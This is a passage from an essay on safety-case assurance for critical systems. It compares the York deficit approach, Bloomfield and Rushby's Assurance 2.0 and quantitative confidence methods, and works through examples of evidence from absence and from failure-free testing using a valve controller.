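The main example of a doubt that remains concerns a system designed to tolerate two faults. Its engineers have good reasons and evidence to expect no more than two on any mission, but a third is always possible. The argument presumably contains a step that divides the cases by the number and kind of faults, and that step is not deductive if it omits the case of three faults. The safety case could include an assumption that no more than two will occur, with a probability attached, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to leave an unresolved defeater on the step because it acknowledges the concern more openly.

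The author then estimates how likely a third fault is and how bad the outcome could be. The product of the two is the risk, and the author compares it with a threshold for concern. In a later paper, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use a system that tolerates a single sensor failure and put the obligation slightly differently. There the author considers how likely it is that calling the doubt residual was a mistake, together with the worst consequences of that mistake. In both versions, the result puts the doubt into one of four categories:

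| Category | Risk compared with the threshold | Example | What the author does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds it | A third fault, if it were likely and disastrous | Eliminates or mitigates it |
| Minor | One falls below it, but many together might not | A warning that a tool could not settle and a person dismissed | Tracks the number and judges the total |
| Manageable | A whole group of minor doubts falls below it | Ten such warnings, perhaps, but not a hundred | May leave them |
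| Negligible | Even many together fall below it | Complaints from a tool about programming style | May leave them |

The example of a significant doubt was added here for illustration and is not part of the published scheme. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the threshold to the system's assessors and, for now, rely on expert review to judge whether a risk is well below it.

The risk from some doubts is hard to estimate even roughly. When a static analysis tool cannot decide whether a piece of code is safe, a person has to review it and may wrongly dismiss the warning, with consequences that are hard to predict. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest collecting statistics on how reliable the reviewers are. In the worst case, every dismissed warning is a real bug, and bugs that each appear very rarely could together cause failures unacceptably often. Developers therefore have to assess the combined risk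 of the doubts they accept. If that risk is too high, they need a more powerful tool or a different kind of analysis.

Authors cannot accept every kind of doubt in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that if authors suspect the lower claims in a step do not really imply the upper claim, they must investigate and remove the doubt, because the consequences could be serious. This rule matters because the logical assessment of a case ignores residual doubts, so a case can be judged sound while containing doubts that would expose a fault if they proved true. A finding of soundness is therefore only as reliable as the experts' judgement that those doubts are small.

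### How this differs from the York view

Both schools allow some doubts to remain, weigh likelihood against consequence, and call for a written record of the decision. Assurance 2.0's categories also resemble York's three bands. But York lets developers leave a tolerable deficit if closing it would cost too much, whereas Assurance 2.0 requires them to eliminate a significant doubt regardless of cost.

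The two approaches also weigh different consequences. York's sensitivity claim is about damage to the safety argument, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby ask about system failures and the harm they could do. In the two-fault system, showing that most of the argument survives a third fault would not be enough if that fault brings down an aircraft.

The schools disagree most about what settles a doubt. In York's insulin pump example, the authors accept the possibility that a word processor corrupted the design document, partly because there are no field reports of such faults. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, "the word processor changed a figure in the design document" is a defeater, and the affected claim is unsupported until somebody deals with it. The absence of reports does not refute the defeater, since the program could have changed a figure without anyone noticing, but an engineer could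 refute it by checking the document's figures against the pump as built. York's sensitivity claim for the word processor already relies on testing and analysis of the pump, so a strict reviewer might accept that half of the argument and ask for more detail.

If the author wants to accept the defeater as a residual doubt, the missing reports still help to show that it is unlikely, much as past missions help to show that a third fault is unlikely. But they cannot answer the defeater on their own. In the valve software, a York author might point out that all four loops appear to count up to a fixed limit and conclude that an infinite loop is improbable. A strict reviewer would ask for a proof that they do, which is hard to refuse when there are only four loops.

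### Rushby's objections to separate confidence arguments

The strict school is divided over York's separate confidence arguments. Goodenough and colleagues adopt the separation and attach their lists of defeaters to York's assurance claim points. Rushby agrees that claims about confidence clutter the main argument, but he would keep only one of York's three kinds of claim point, the one on links to evidence. He thinks a further reason for confidence can add something there, because several items of evidence can support a claim cumulatively.

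He sees nothing to be confident about in a link to context, because he treats context as a definition of terms, and a definition cannot be right or wrong. He takes this reading from Patrick Graydon, who also co-wrote York's 2011 paper.

His case against claim points on inferences is more elaborate. If lower claims suggest an upper claim without guaranteeing it, then unless the step is fallacious, some missing premise would make it deductive. An author who knows anything about that premise should add it to the argument. Otherwise, the author can't say how much doubt it leaves, and so can't say how many confidence claims would make up for it. Rushby concludes that such claims open "Pandora's Box" when the step is not deductive and add nothing when it is. He also complains that York gives no guidance on how to assess what they contribute.

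York separated out the confidence argument because mixed arguments had grown so long that reviewers could miss a weak step. Rushby's remedy still needs the extra material. To make the step over hazards deductive, the author has to claim that the hazard list is complete and support this with evidence that a competent team used an accepted method. York would put the same evidence into a confidence argument, so that readers could follow the hazards and their controls without reading through it.

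York also makes a good reply that not all context consists of definitions. A list of failure modes, for example, can be wrong for the application. Rushby would record the suitability of the list as an assumption, so here too the dispute is largely about where to write the doubt down. His point about inferences is harder to answer. Once someone has named a deficit, such as a possible infinite loop, he can fairly ask why "the software contains no infinite loop" is not a claim in the main argument, with its own evidence. Neither layout helps with a doubt that nobody has thought of, and Rushby admits that no author can rule out an unknown exception. He still prefers the deductive form because it commits the author to a definite list of conditions that reviewers can challenge.

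### The cost of answering every doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call indefeasibility "very demanding". The York researchers had warned that developers could go on generating evidence forever, and the stricter view seems to encourage this because it lets any reviewer suspend a claim by doubting it.

In 2015 Rushby considered a narrower version of the objection, that deductive steps are too hard to construct and assemble into a whole case. He replied that the difficulty may be real, and that a looser argument would then only hide it. Authors can choose their intermediate claims, and a good choice can make an argument manageable, as a well-chosen lemma does for a mathematical proof. If they still cannot build a satisfactory argument for the system, he thought they should change its design.

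Bloomfield and Rushby have several answers for indefeasibility as a whole. Work can stop when no credible doubt could change the decision, so the standard also limits the search for doubts that it requires. Authors can reuse ready-made arguments for common topics, such as what a certain kind of testing establishes, and software can assemble much of a case from them. For less critical systems, authors can also accept weaker evidence, for instance by testing every branch of the code instead of meeting a more exacting measure of coverage. The case is then cheaper and still sound, though it deserves less confidence. The aviation guideline DO-178C already takes a similar approach, setting 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for Level D, the lowest level Rushby discusses. He would rather weaken the evidence evenly than delete claims, because a deductive step with a claim missing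 is no longer deductive.

Requiring less evidence brings cost back into the decision, though at a different point than in the York approach. The strict author decides in advance how much evidence a system of this importance needs, while the York author may weigh the cost of closing each gap as it comes up. It remains unclear how expensive the strict method is on a large system. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby had one small but realistic worked example, with others in development.

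For valve software with four loops, the two views would require almost the same work. Suppose the program had 2,000 loops and the analysis tool could not determine whether 60 of them terminate. A York author could argue that infinite loops are rare in such code and that the independent timer would move the valve to safety anyway. A strict author could use the timer too, but would need to have each of the 60 loops examined, show that the total risk from any still in doubt was small, and rewrite the code if it was not.

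## The quantitative view: calculate what a gap costs in confidence

The York and strict views both rely on quantities but mostly describe them in words. A York author has to show that counter-evidence is "sufficiently unlikely" and that sensitivity is "acceptably low". A strict author with 60 undecided loops has to show that their combined risk is small. Suppose the valve controller's developers have two deficits and can close only one. They need a scale to tell which one leaves more doubt.

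Words can also hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood "fair chance" differently and the confusion contributed to the failure. As a counterexample, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the O-ring seals in the cold. They think numbers can suppress judgement when used carelessly but sharpen it when they have a proper basis. The numbers they mean are assessors' subjective probabilities.

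Another argument for numbers is that people are bad at combining many uncertain judgements in their heads. *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Chang and colleagues, 2013) therefore proposes that a reviewer judge only the basic elements of an argument, such as single items of evidence, and use arithmetic to combine those judgements.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts. Each node represents one fact, such as whether a program contains an infinite loop, and an arrow runs from it to any node whose probability depends on it. The analyst enters a probability for each node with no incoming arrows. For every other node, the analyst enters a table of its probabilities under each combination of the facts it depends on. Software then calculates the remaining probabilities.

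Here is a small network for the valve controller, with numbers invented for illustration. The claim that the software always returns a value depends on whether the functional test results are trustworthy (probability 0.95) and whether the program is free of infinite loops (probability 0.90). The second probability is only an estimate because nobody has done the control flow analysis.

| Test results | Infinite loop | Probability of this combination | Probability that the claim is then true |
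|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | None | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 0.99 |
| Not trustworthy | None | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | 0.80 |
| Either | Present | 0.10 | 0 |

The analyst multiplies the last two columns in each row and adds the products to get the confidence in the claim, which is about 0.88. Suppose the developers did the control flow analysis, found nothing, and could justify raising the 0.90 to 0.99. Confidence would rise to about 0.97, so by this calculation the missing analysis lowers confidence by nine percentage points. If they instead removed all doubt about the test results, confidence would rise only to 0.89. With these numbers, they should do the analysis first.

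A network can also represent dependencies that a safety argument leaves out. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers derive both the software and the test oracle from one specification. If the specification is wrong, both may contain the same error, and the software can pass tests it should fail. Because the argument doesn't record this connection, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that no automatic method can derive such a network from the argument. They criticise an earlier method by Denney, Pai and Habli, which attempts this. That method includes a node for whether the assurance deficits are acceptable, but they find the node unrelated to the structure of the safety argument.

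The probabilities are harder to obtain than the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the ones in their example, and they see more value in changing the inputs and observing the effect than in any single result. A single probability also doesn't show how much the analyst knows. If an analyst enters 0.5 for "no infinite loop", a reader can't tell whether half of all similar programs were found to contain one or the analyst had no idea.

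### Dempster-Shafer belief

Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes "unknown" from "false". In the version that Ayoub and colleagues use, the reviewer divides a total of 1 among three possibilities for each item of evidence: that it is sufficient to support its claim, that it is insufficient, and that it could be either. The reviewer bases these judgements on a York-style confidence argument.

Ayoub and colleagues ask about insufficiency partly to counteract confirmation bias. They cite the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The people who wrote and reviewed it took the aircraft's past success as a sign that it was safe, and they missed the design flaws that led to the loss of a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

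Their worked example includes a hazard that must occur with a probability below one in a million. Two items of evidence each address the whole claim. The reviewer rates a fault tree analysis, which traces how failures could combine to cause the hazard, at 0.7 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.2 uncertain. The test results get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To combine the two, the reviewer multiplies every part of one rating by every part of the other and sorts the products:

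- **Sufficient:** 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66
- **Insufficient:** 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09
- **Uncertain:** 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- **Contradictory:** 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19

The rule discards the contradictory part and divides each of the other parts by their sum, 0.81. This gives the claim values of 0.815 sufficient, 0.111 insufficient and 0.074 uncertain.

The calculation treats a deficit as a missing item of support, with all of its belief assigned to "uncertain" and none to "sufficient" or "insufficient". The reviewer decides how much of the claim the missing item should have covered. In the full example, the argument addresses two hazards, and the belief that it does so sufficiently averages 0.726. The hazard list includes a third hazard that the argument does not address, so a third of the support is missing and the figure falls to 0.484. The argument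 also does not cover hazards that build up together. The reviewer gives this gap a weight of 30%, which reduces the figure to 0.339. The reviewer also believes that the list omits three of six hazards, which halves the remaining figure.

The top claim is then 0.169 sufficient, 0.022 insufficient and 0.809 uncertain. Ayoub and colleagues expect a reviewer to reject this argument, even though hardly any belief is assigned to "insufficient". Nobody has found anything wrong with the system, but most of it has not been examined. The large uncertain share is the numerical equivalent of York's "blind spots". In the valve controller, the missing loop analysis would also move belief to "uncertain", whereas finding a real loop would move it to "insufficient".

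The combination rule is valid only if the items of evidence are independent. Ayoub and colleagues concede that the evidence in many safety arguments is not independent, and leave this problem for later work.

### The NASA study

Patrick Graydon, one of the York authors, later tested such techniques at NASA with Michael Holloway. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) covers twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one uses weighted averages.

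They first asked what evidence the inventors had that their techniques work. Most offered a single worked example with a plausible result. Only two of the techniques came with data from people:

- In an experiment by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students assessed short arguments. On a verbal scale with steps such as "high confidence" and "very high confidence", the students' answers differed from the technique's by about one step, much as they differed from their own earlier answers. But the inventors had used the same answers to calibrate the technique.
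- In a survey by Nair and colleagues, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway doubt that the experts could know this without data on its accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases in which each technique produces an implausible result. They began by reproducing the inventors' own example and changed it as little as they could. They kept any equal weights or particular combination rule the inventors had used, so that nobody could easily dismiss the result as a misuse of the technique. They found such a case for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and they considered the third's example an unsuitable starting point.

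One of the nine is the technique of Ayoub and colleagues. Graydon and Holloway expanded the example to 21 hazards. Formal verification supports the claims that the first 20 no longer exist, each rated 0.8 sufficient, and the fault tree analysis and tests support the claim about the last. The technique rates the top claim 0.801 sufficient. They then supposed that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, which makes that proof worthless. Its rating falls from 0.8 to 0.05, but the top claim's rating falls only to 0.765. In another variant, the proof is good but hazard 21 turns out in operation to occur far more often than its limit allows, and the top claim is still rated 0.777 sufficient.

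In all three versions, the uncertain part stays just under 0.1, so a reviewer who compared only the totals would accept the argument each time. This happens because the calculation averages 21 equally weighted hazards. A single uncontrolled hazard can make a system unsafe, but losing all support for one of the verified hazards would lower the total by at most 0.8/21, or about 0.04.

Another case is a Bayesian technique by Zhao and colleagues. Their example argues that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. Zhao and colleagues entered 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete and obtained 89.46% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway raised the confidence in completeness to 99.9%, the result was 89.996%. When they cut it to 0.1%, the result was still 86.404%. Someone with almost no confidence that the list is complete could not plausibly be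 86% confident that the system is safe.

Some techniques err in the opposite direction. One rule in Cyra and Górski's technique multiplies the beliefs in separate claims, so small doubts quickly add up. Graydon and Holloway tried it on an argument covering 20 hazards. They started with high confidence or better that the developers had controlled each hazard, but obtained very low confidence in the system.

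They also raise practical objections. Nobody has a trustworthy source for the probabilities and weights. One technique requires twelve network nodes and nine probabilities for every step of an argument that may have thousands of steps. Few of the papers explain how to turn the result into a decision, so a reader given a result of 80% can't tell whether that is enough.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. They suggest testing whether different people who assess the same argument get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last test would be slow, because accidents are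 rare and most safety cases are confidential.

### What supporters of numbers can reply

A supporter might say that a technique can be accurate overall and still fail in a few odd cases. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility, but say that only studies of typical analysts and typical arguments could establish it. A supporter might also say that reviewers have to judge confidence somehow, and no alternative has a better record. Graydon and Holloway answer that a number of unknown quality may be riskier than a verbal judgement of unknown quality, because people are more inclined to trust the number.

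Ayoub and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem of the worthless proof. They wrote that if one premise is enough to defeat an argument, the reviewer can check that premise and reject the argument without any calculation. This is sensible, but the reviewer then makes the most important decision, whether the system is acceptable, without using the average.

Bloomfield and Rushby base their 2025 method on that separation. Assessors first establish that the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters, and only then calculate probabilities. In the 21-hazard example, they would not accept the claim about hazard 20 as true, so they would stop and repair the case before any calculation could hide the problem. This answers the example as published, but it gives less protection if assessors mistakenly accept a weak claim, because an average over many hazards would still hide the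 weakness unless someone also looked at the individual figures. Bloomfield and Rushby do expect assessors to use the numbers to find claims that are true but only weakly supported.

They also choose the formula according to how the lower claims relate to the upper one. For three lower claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, their formulas include these:

| Relation between the lower claims | Calculation | Confidence in the upper claim |
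|---|---|---|
| All must hold, with no assumption about how they depend on one another | Add the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part | Average the confidences | 0.85 |
| Each independently supports the whole claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

In earlier work they used the calculations in the top two rows, but they now recommend them only in special circumstances because these calculations give very low confidence in the top claim of any large argument. The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, so choosing the right row matters a lot.

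Whichever formula they use, they multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. In the example with hazards A and B, the side-claim is that the hazard list is complete. With 90% confidence in the lower claims, 85% confidence that the list is complete gives 76.5% confidence in safety. If confidence in the list is near zero, confidence in safety is also near zero, which is far more plausible than 86%.

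Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim can give odd results in other cases. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying that by 90% confidence that the methods are independent and diverse enough gives just under 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that a second kind of evidence adds little when its independence is doubtful. But the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the tests are no worse.

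Graydon and Holloway had also complained that results change when someone splits one hazard into several. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with two claims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If ten claims at 95% replace the first one, the average rises to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because a good argument divides naturally and evidence for a smaller part would usually be weaker. Their formula offers a better answer, because it lets assessors weight each part in proportion to its risk. If the ten new claims share the weight of the old one, the result remains 72.5%. Assessors then need a defensible weight for every hazard, but the NASA study found that inventors of such techniques had not explained how to get one.

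Assessors can leave a residual doubt out of the calculation if they have shown that its risk is negligible, or they can enter a justified figure for their confidence that the doubt will have no effect.

Bloomfield and Rushby also show how to convert confidence into risk. They multiply the risk if the argument is right by the probability that it is right, multiply the risk if it is wrong by the probability that it is wrong, and add the two. In an example, again with invented numbers, the chance of a valve accident in a year is 1 in 100,000 if the safety argument is right and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. If the 0.88 from the network is taken as confidence in the whole argument, the overall chance is about 13 in 100,000. At 0.97, after the control flow analysis, it is about 4 in 100,000. The developers could compare that reduction with the cost of the analysis.

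These replies remove the faults that the NASA study exposed, but they do not provide the validation it called for, which would require trials with assessors or a record of how systems performed.

### Uncertain until strong knowledge settles it

Another response to the problem is to calculate with only three values, as Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues propose in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (ESREL 2025). They object that a probability doesn't show how much the person who chose it knew. In their scheme, a claim is true or false only if strong knowledge settles it, and otherwise it is uncertain.

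Knowledge counts as strong if it meets four conditions. The evidence must point consistently in one direction, and someone must have actively looked for counter-evidence. Its interpretation must be uncontroversial. Its source must be trustworthy, or a trusted party must have verified it. The methods behind it must be recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts must have examined them. If the knowledge is weaker, assessors may still assume a claim is true, provided somebody can either enforce it or detect when it becomes false and respond.

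The values then pass up the argument. If the justification for a step is true, the upper claim takes the value that the lower claims give it. If the justification is false or uncertain, the upper claim is uncertain, whatever values the lower claims have. Hafver and colleagues apply this to a tool that finds cracks in photographs, to judge whether it performs as well as experts who inspect the structure up close. In the tests, the tool matched experts who looked at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks on the real structure than in photographs, and this doubt alone makes the top claim uncertain.

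Hafver and colleagues would reject any argument that still contains uncertainty. They show that a probability formula could reproduce their rule and help rank the uncertainties, but they warn against using it because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They say they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

In the valve controller, the claim that the program has no infinite loop would be uncertain until someone did the control flow analysis. Because the independent timer detects a hang and responds to it, the developers might be able to treat the absence of infinite loops as a controlled assumption. Without the timer, the scheme would give the same result for a program with one doubtful loop as for a program with 60, so it would not help the developers decide which deficit to close first.

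Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, presents Certus, a method that falls between verbal and numerical assessment. Assessors express belief in phrases such as "very high belief", and a formal language defines how these levels combine. This gives developers a rough ranking without precise numbers, but they still have to choose the rules for combining the levels.

### What York gains and loses without numbers

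Hawkins and colleagues left numbers out of the 2011 pattern, so nobody has to invent inputs to fill a table. This also protects the pattern from the worst of the NASA study's examples. It has a separate claim for each deficit, so strong support for 20 hazards can't make up for worthless proof for another. The safety case's author has to give a reason, such as the fixed limits on the four loops, and a reviewer can check that more easily than a probability of 0.90.

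The NASA study's requirement for validation also applies to York's pattern, but a reviewer is less likely to mistake a paragraph of argument for a measurement.

The drawback is that authors using the York approach have only their judgement for ranking deficits or deciding what closing one is worth. An author and a reviewer may also fail to notice that they disagree. Both could call an infinite loop "unlikely" while the author means one chance in 10,000 and the reviewer means one in ten. If the timer fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the author would put the chance of a loop with no working backup at one in a million and the reviewer at one in a thousand. For a reactor's coolant valve, they would probably want to settle that difference before accepting the gap. Writing a rough range next to "unlikely" would reveal the disagreement, even if neither trusted the figures enough to calculate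 with them.

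## When does finding no counter-evidence count in a claim's favour?

An author who calls an infinite loop unlikely needs grounds for saying so. The easiest to offer is that nobody has found one. But "there is no evidence of an infinite loop" can mean any of three things:

- Nobody has looked for a loop.
- Somebody has looked and found none.
- A loop is unlikely to exist.

CC5, the counter-evidence claim in the York pattern, is that a loop is unlikely to exist. A search that found nothing can support this claim, but how strongly depends on the search. If nobody has searched, the claim needs other support, such as the fixed limits on the valve software's four loops.

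### The argument from ignorance

The argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, and textbooks usually class it as a fallacy. In 1950, for example, Senator Joseph McCarthy supported an accusation by saying that nothing in the files disproved the person's Communist connections, but the same would be true of anyone who had never been investigated.

The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996) that some arguments of this form are reasonable. They depend on the further premise that people would know about the thing if it existed. A traveller who finds no mention of a town in a railway timetable can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. For the valve controller, the premise would be that if the program contained an infinite loop, the engineers would have found it by now. Functional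 tests alone don't justify that premise. Even when the premise is reasonable, Walton treats the conclusion as a presumption, which people should give up if they learn otherwise.

By Walton's test, a drone battery's fault-free record is evidence that the battery is healthy if a reliable monitor has checked it on every flight. The record means little if nobody has checked the battery or the monitor is out of calibration. Safety engineers sometimes reject any argument from a lack of counter-evidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) lists the argument as a fallacy, with the example of a drone battery that must be healthy because it has never had a fault. The reason given is that a lack of evidence of faults is not evidence of health. This is too strict by Walton's test, because it also rules out records from reliable monitoring.

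The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford replaced Walton's premise with probabilities in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). They compare "ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't" with "this drug is safe because tests have found no toxic effects". Both arguments have the same form, but the one about the drug is much stronger because the tests would probably have revealed any toxic effects. In their earlier experiments, people judging arguments about a drug's side effects found the conclusion more convincing when it rested on 50 studies instead of one. People's prior beliefs about the drug also affected their judgements.

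Finding no counter-evidence can be strong or weak evidence for a claim. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober explains that failing to observe something counts against its existence only if its existence would have made the observation more likely. He discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of someone who catches only large fish with a net that can't hold small ones. That person has learned nothing about whether the lake contains small fish. Similarly, if functional tests never use unusual combinations of inputs, finding no infinite loops is not evidence that those combinations won't cause one.

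The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a related condition for knowledge, that a person would not hold the belief if it were false. An engineer who would still trust the software after the same tests, even if it contained a loop, does not meet this condition. Nozick called this condition "sensitivity", but it is unrelated to York's sensitivity claim.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

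Let *q* be the probability, before any search, that counter-evidence exists. Let *d* be the detection probability, which is the chance that a search would find counter-evidence if it existed. Assume that the search produces no false alarms, so it never reports a loop that isn't there. A search can then find nothing in two ways:

- A loop exists and the search misses it, with probability *q*(1 − *d*).
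- No loop exists, with probability 1 − *q*.

These add up to 1 − *qd*, the overall probability of finding nothing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a loop exists even though the search found nothing:

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

Suppose that *q* is 0.2, a figure invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 programs like the valve controller's, 200 would then contain an infinite loop. An analysis with a detection probability of 0.9 would find 180 of these and miss 20. It would find nothing in 820 programs, of which 20 (2.4%) would contain a loop. If the detection probability were only 0.1, the analysis would find nothing in 980 programs, of which 180 (18.4%) would contain a loop.

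| Detection probability | Probability of a loop after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 (nobody looked) | 20% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0% |

An engineer could truthfully write "we searched and found no infinite loop" in the last three rows, so a reviewer needs to know how the engineer searched.

A reviewer also needs to know how likely a loop was before the search. If *q* is 0.02 because similar programs have rarely contained loops, the poor search, which has a detection probability of 0.1, leaves a 1.8% chance of a loop. This is lower than the 2.4% that the good search leaves for the more doubtful program, but most of the confidence comes from experience with other programs. The author should cite that experience as evidence instead of relying on the search.

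Repeating a search helps only if the new attempt could find something the old one missed. Ten independent searches, each with a detection probability of 0.1, would find an existing loop 65% of the time, so finding nothing in all ten would reduce the probability of a loop from 20% to 8%. Running the same tests ten times with the same inputs and finding nothing would reduce it only to 18.4%.

Hawkins and colleagues ask how likely the missing control flow analysis would be to detect an infinite loop, but a low answer can mislead. Taken literally, the answer is *qd*, because a loop must exist (*q*) and the analysis must find it (*d*). With a prior of 0.2 and a weak analysis that finds one loop in ten, the answer is only 2%, although the chance of a loop is 20%. A low answer is reassuring only if the analysis would find nearly every loop. An author can avoid this problem by estimating *q* and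 *d* separately.

### Who would notice, and who would report?

The York insulin pump example cites the absence of field reports about faults in the word processor. Nobody ran a search with a known detection probability, so a reviewer has to work out how a fault would have led to a report. The program would have to corrupt someone's document, and a reader would have to notice the error, blame the program instead of a typing mistake, and take the trouble to report it. The report would then have to reach whoever wrote the safety case. A crash is hard to miss, but a reader may never notice a changed digit in a table.

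Suppose each occurrence of the fault has a 1% chance of leading to a report the author would see. If the fault has corrupted 500 other documents, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If it has corrupted only five, the chance is about 5%. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence against a common fault but almost none against a rare one. A rare fault is also less likely to have affected this particular design document, which supports the York argument. This support is weaker if the document is unusual, for example because it contains long tables of doses in a format that few other people use.

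The absence of reports about patients tampering with their pumps is weaker evidence. The patient who altered a pump is the person most likely to know about it, and may have good reason not to mention it. The manufacturer might hear of it only after the pump malfunctioned or a clinic inspected it. Patients' reputation for being responsible suggests that tampering is rare, but doesn't make it easier to detect. The manufacturer could learn more by inspecting a sample of returned pumps.

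Hawkins (2025) returns to a similar pump in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, this time relying on tests rather than an absence of reports. The developers answer the doubt about tampering by arguing that nobody could credibly modify the pump after it leaves the factory, and they cite pre-release tests that show it to be tamper-proof. It is easier for a reviewer to examine how hard the testers tried to open or alter the pump than to estimate how many patients would admit to tampering.

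Reports can also fail to reach the people who treat a lack of reports as evidence for a claim. The maker of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, told one hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although two had already occurred elsewhere.

### Testing without a failure

For tests that imitate real use, engineers can calculate how much a run without failures shows. Suppose the valve controller fails on a fraction *p* of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it must move the valve. If the demands are independent, the chance of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 1% after 4,603 demands:

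0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01

About 4,603 demands without a failure therefore support the claim, at 99% confidence, that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The 99% means that a controller that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands or more would have at most a 1% chance of passing the test. The probability that a passing controller is good enough also depends on what engineers knew about it beforehand, just as the loop calculation depends on *q*.

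The calculation depends on four conditions. The demands must be independent, so opening the same valve 4,603 times under identical conditions may amount to little more than one test. They must be representative of the demands the controller will face in service, including rare situations in their proper proportion. The software must stay the same throughout, because a repair can introduce new faults. The testers must also notice every failure, which is a particular concern with infinite loops. Software that hangs leaves the valve where the last command put it, so if the correct response to a demand was to leave the valve alone, the hang would look like a pass.

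Even if all these conditions are met, the tests support a claim about how often the controller fails, but not necessarily the claim that its program contains no infinite loop. The table again starts from a 20% chance that the program contains an infinite loop and varies how often such a loop would stop the controller. The figures are invented for illustration.

| How often the loop would stop the controller | Chance that 4,603 demands would reveal it | Probability of a loop after no failures |
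|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 99% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 37% | 13.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 demands | 0.5% | 19.9% |

The tests are almost useless for finding the loop in the bottom row. Whether this matters depends on how the plant uses the valve. At 1,000 demands a day, the controller would hang about once every three years. That would be tolerable in a fountain but not in a reactor. If the author needs to claim that the software always returns a value, control flow analysis is much better evidence than several thousand more tests.

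The formula also shows an error in another entry in Gohar and colleagues' list of fallacies. They say that someone who calls a drone safe because its last 100 flights had no problems commits the gambler's fallacy. That fallacy is the belief that past results change the odds of an independent event, such as thinking a roulette wheel is due to land on red. Someone who uses past flights to estimate an unknown failure rate isn't making that mistake. If the flights were independent and representative, 100 successes support a failure probability below 4.5% per flight at 99% confidence. The flights are therefore evidence of safety, but they aren't enough to call the drone safe, because it could still fail on one flight in 25.

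Engineers cannot show that software meets much stricter targets. Designers of critical aircraft systems, for example, often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if engineers start with almost no information about a program and it runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. To be confident about a billion hours, engineers would therefore need to observe roughly a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from the development process, earlier products and formal proof, and concluded that none of it could close so large a gap.

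Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the same calculation as before, a target of one failure in a billion hours requires about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure for 99% confidence. This would take one machine about 525,000 years, or 1,000 machines in parallel about 525 years. Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write separate versions of a program, so that a system could compare their outputs. The calculated failure rate is then tiny, but only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take just as much testing.

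These results limit what the author of a safety case can claim from tests alone. Software may still be this reliable, and an author may still be able to establish a narrower claim by analysis. For the valve controller, a proof that all four loops end would cover inputs that nobody could test in a lifetime, but it would not rule out other kinds of failure.

### When the searcher wants to find nothing

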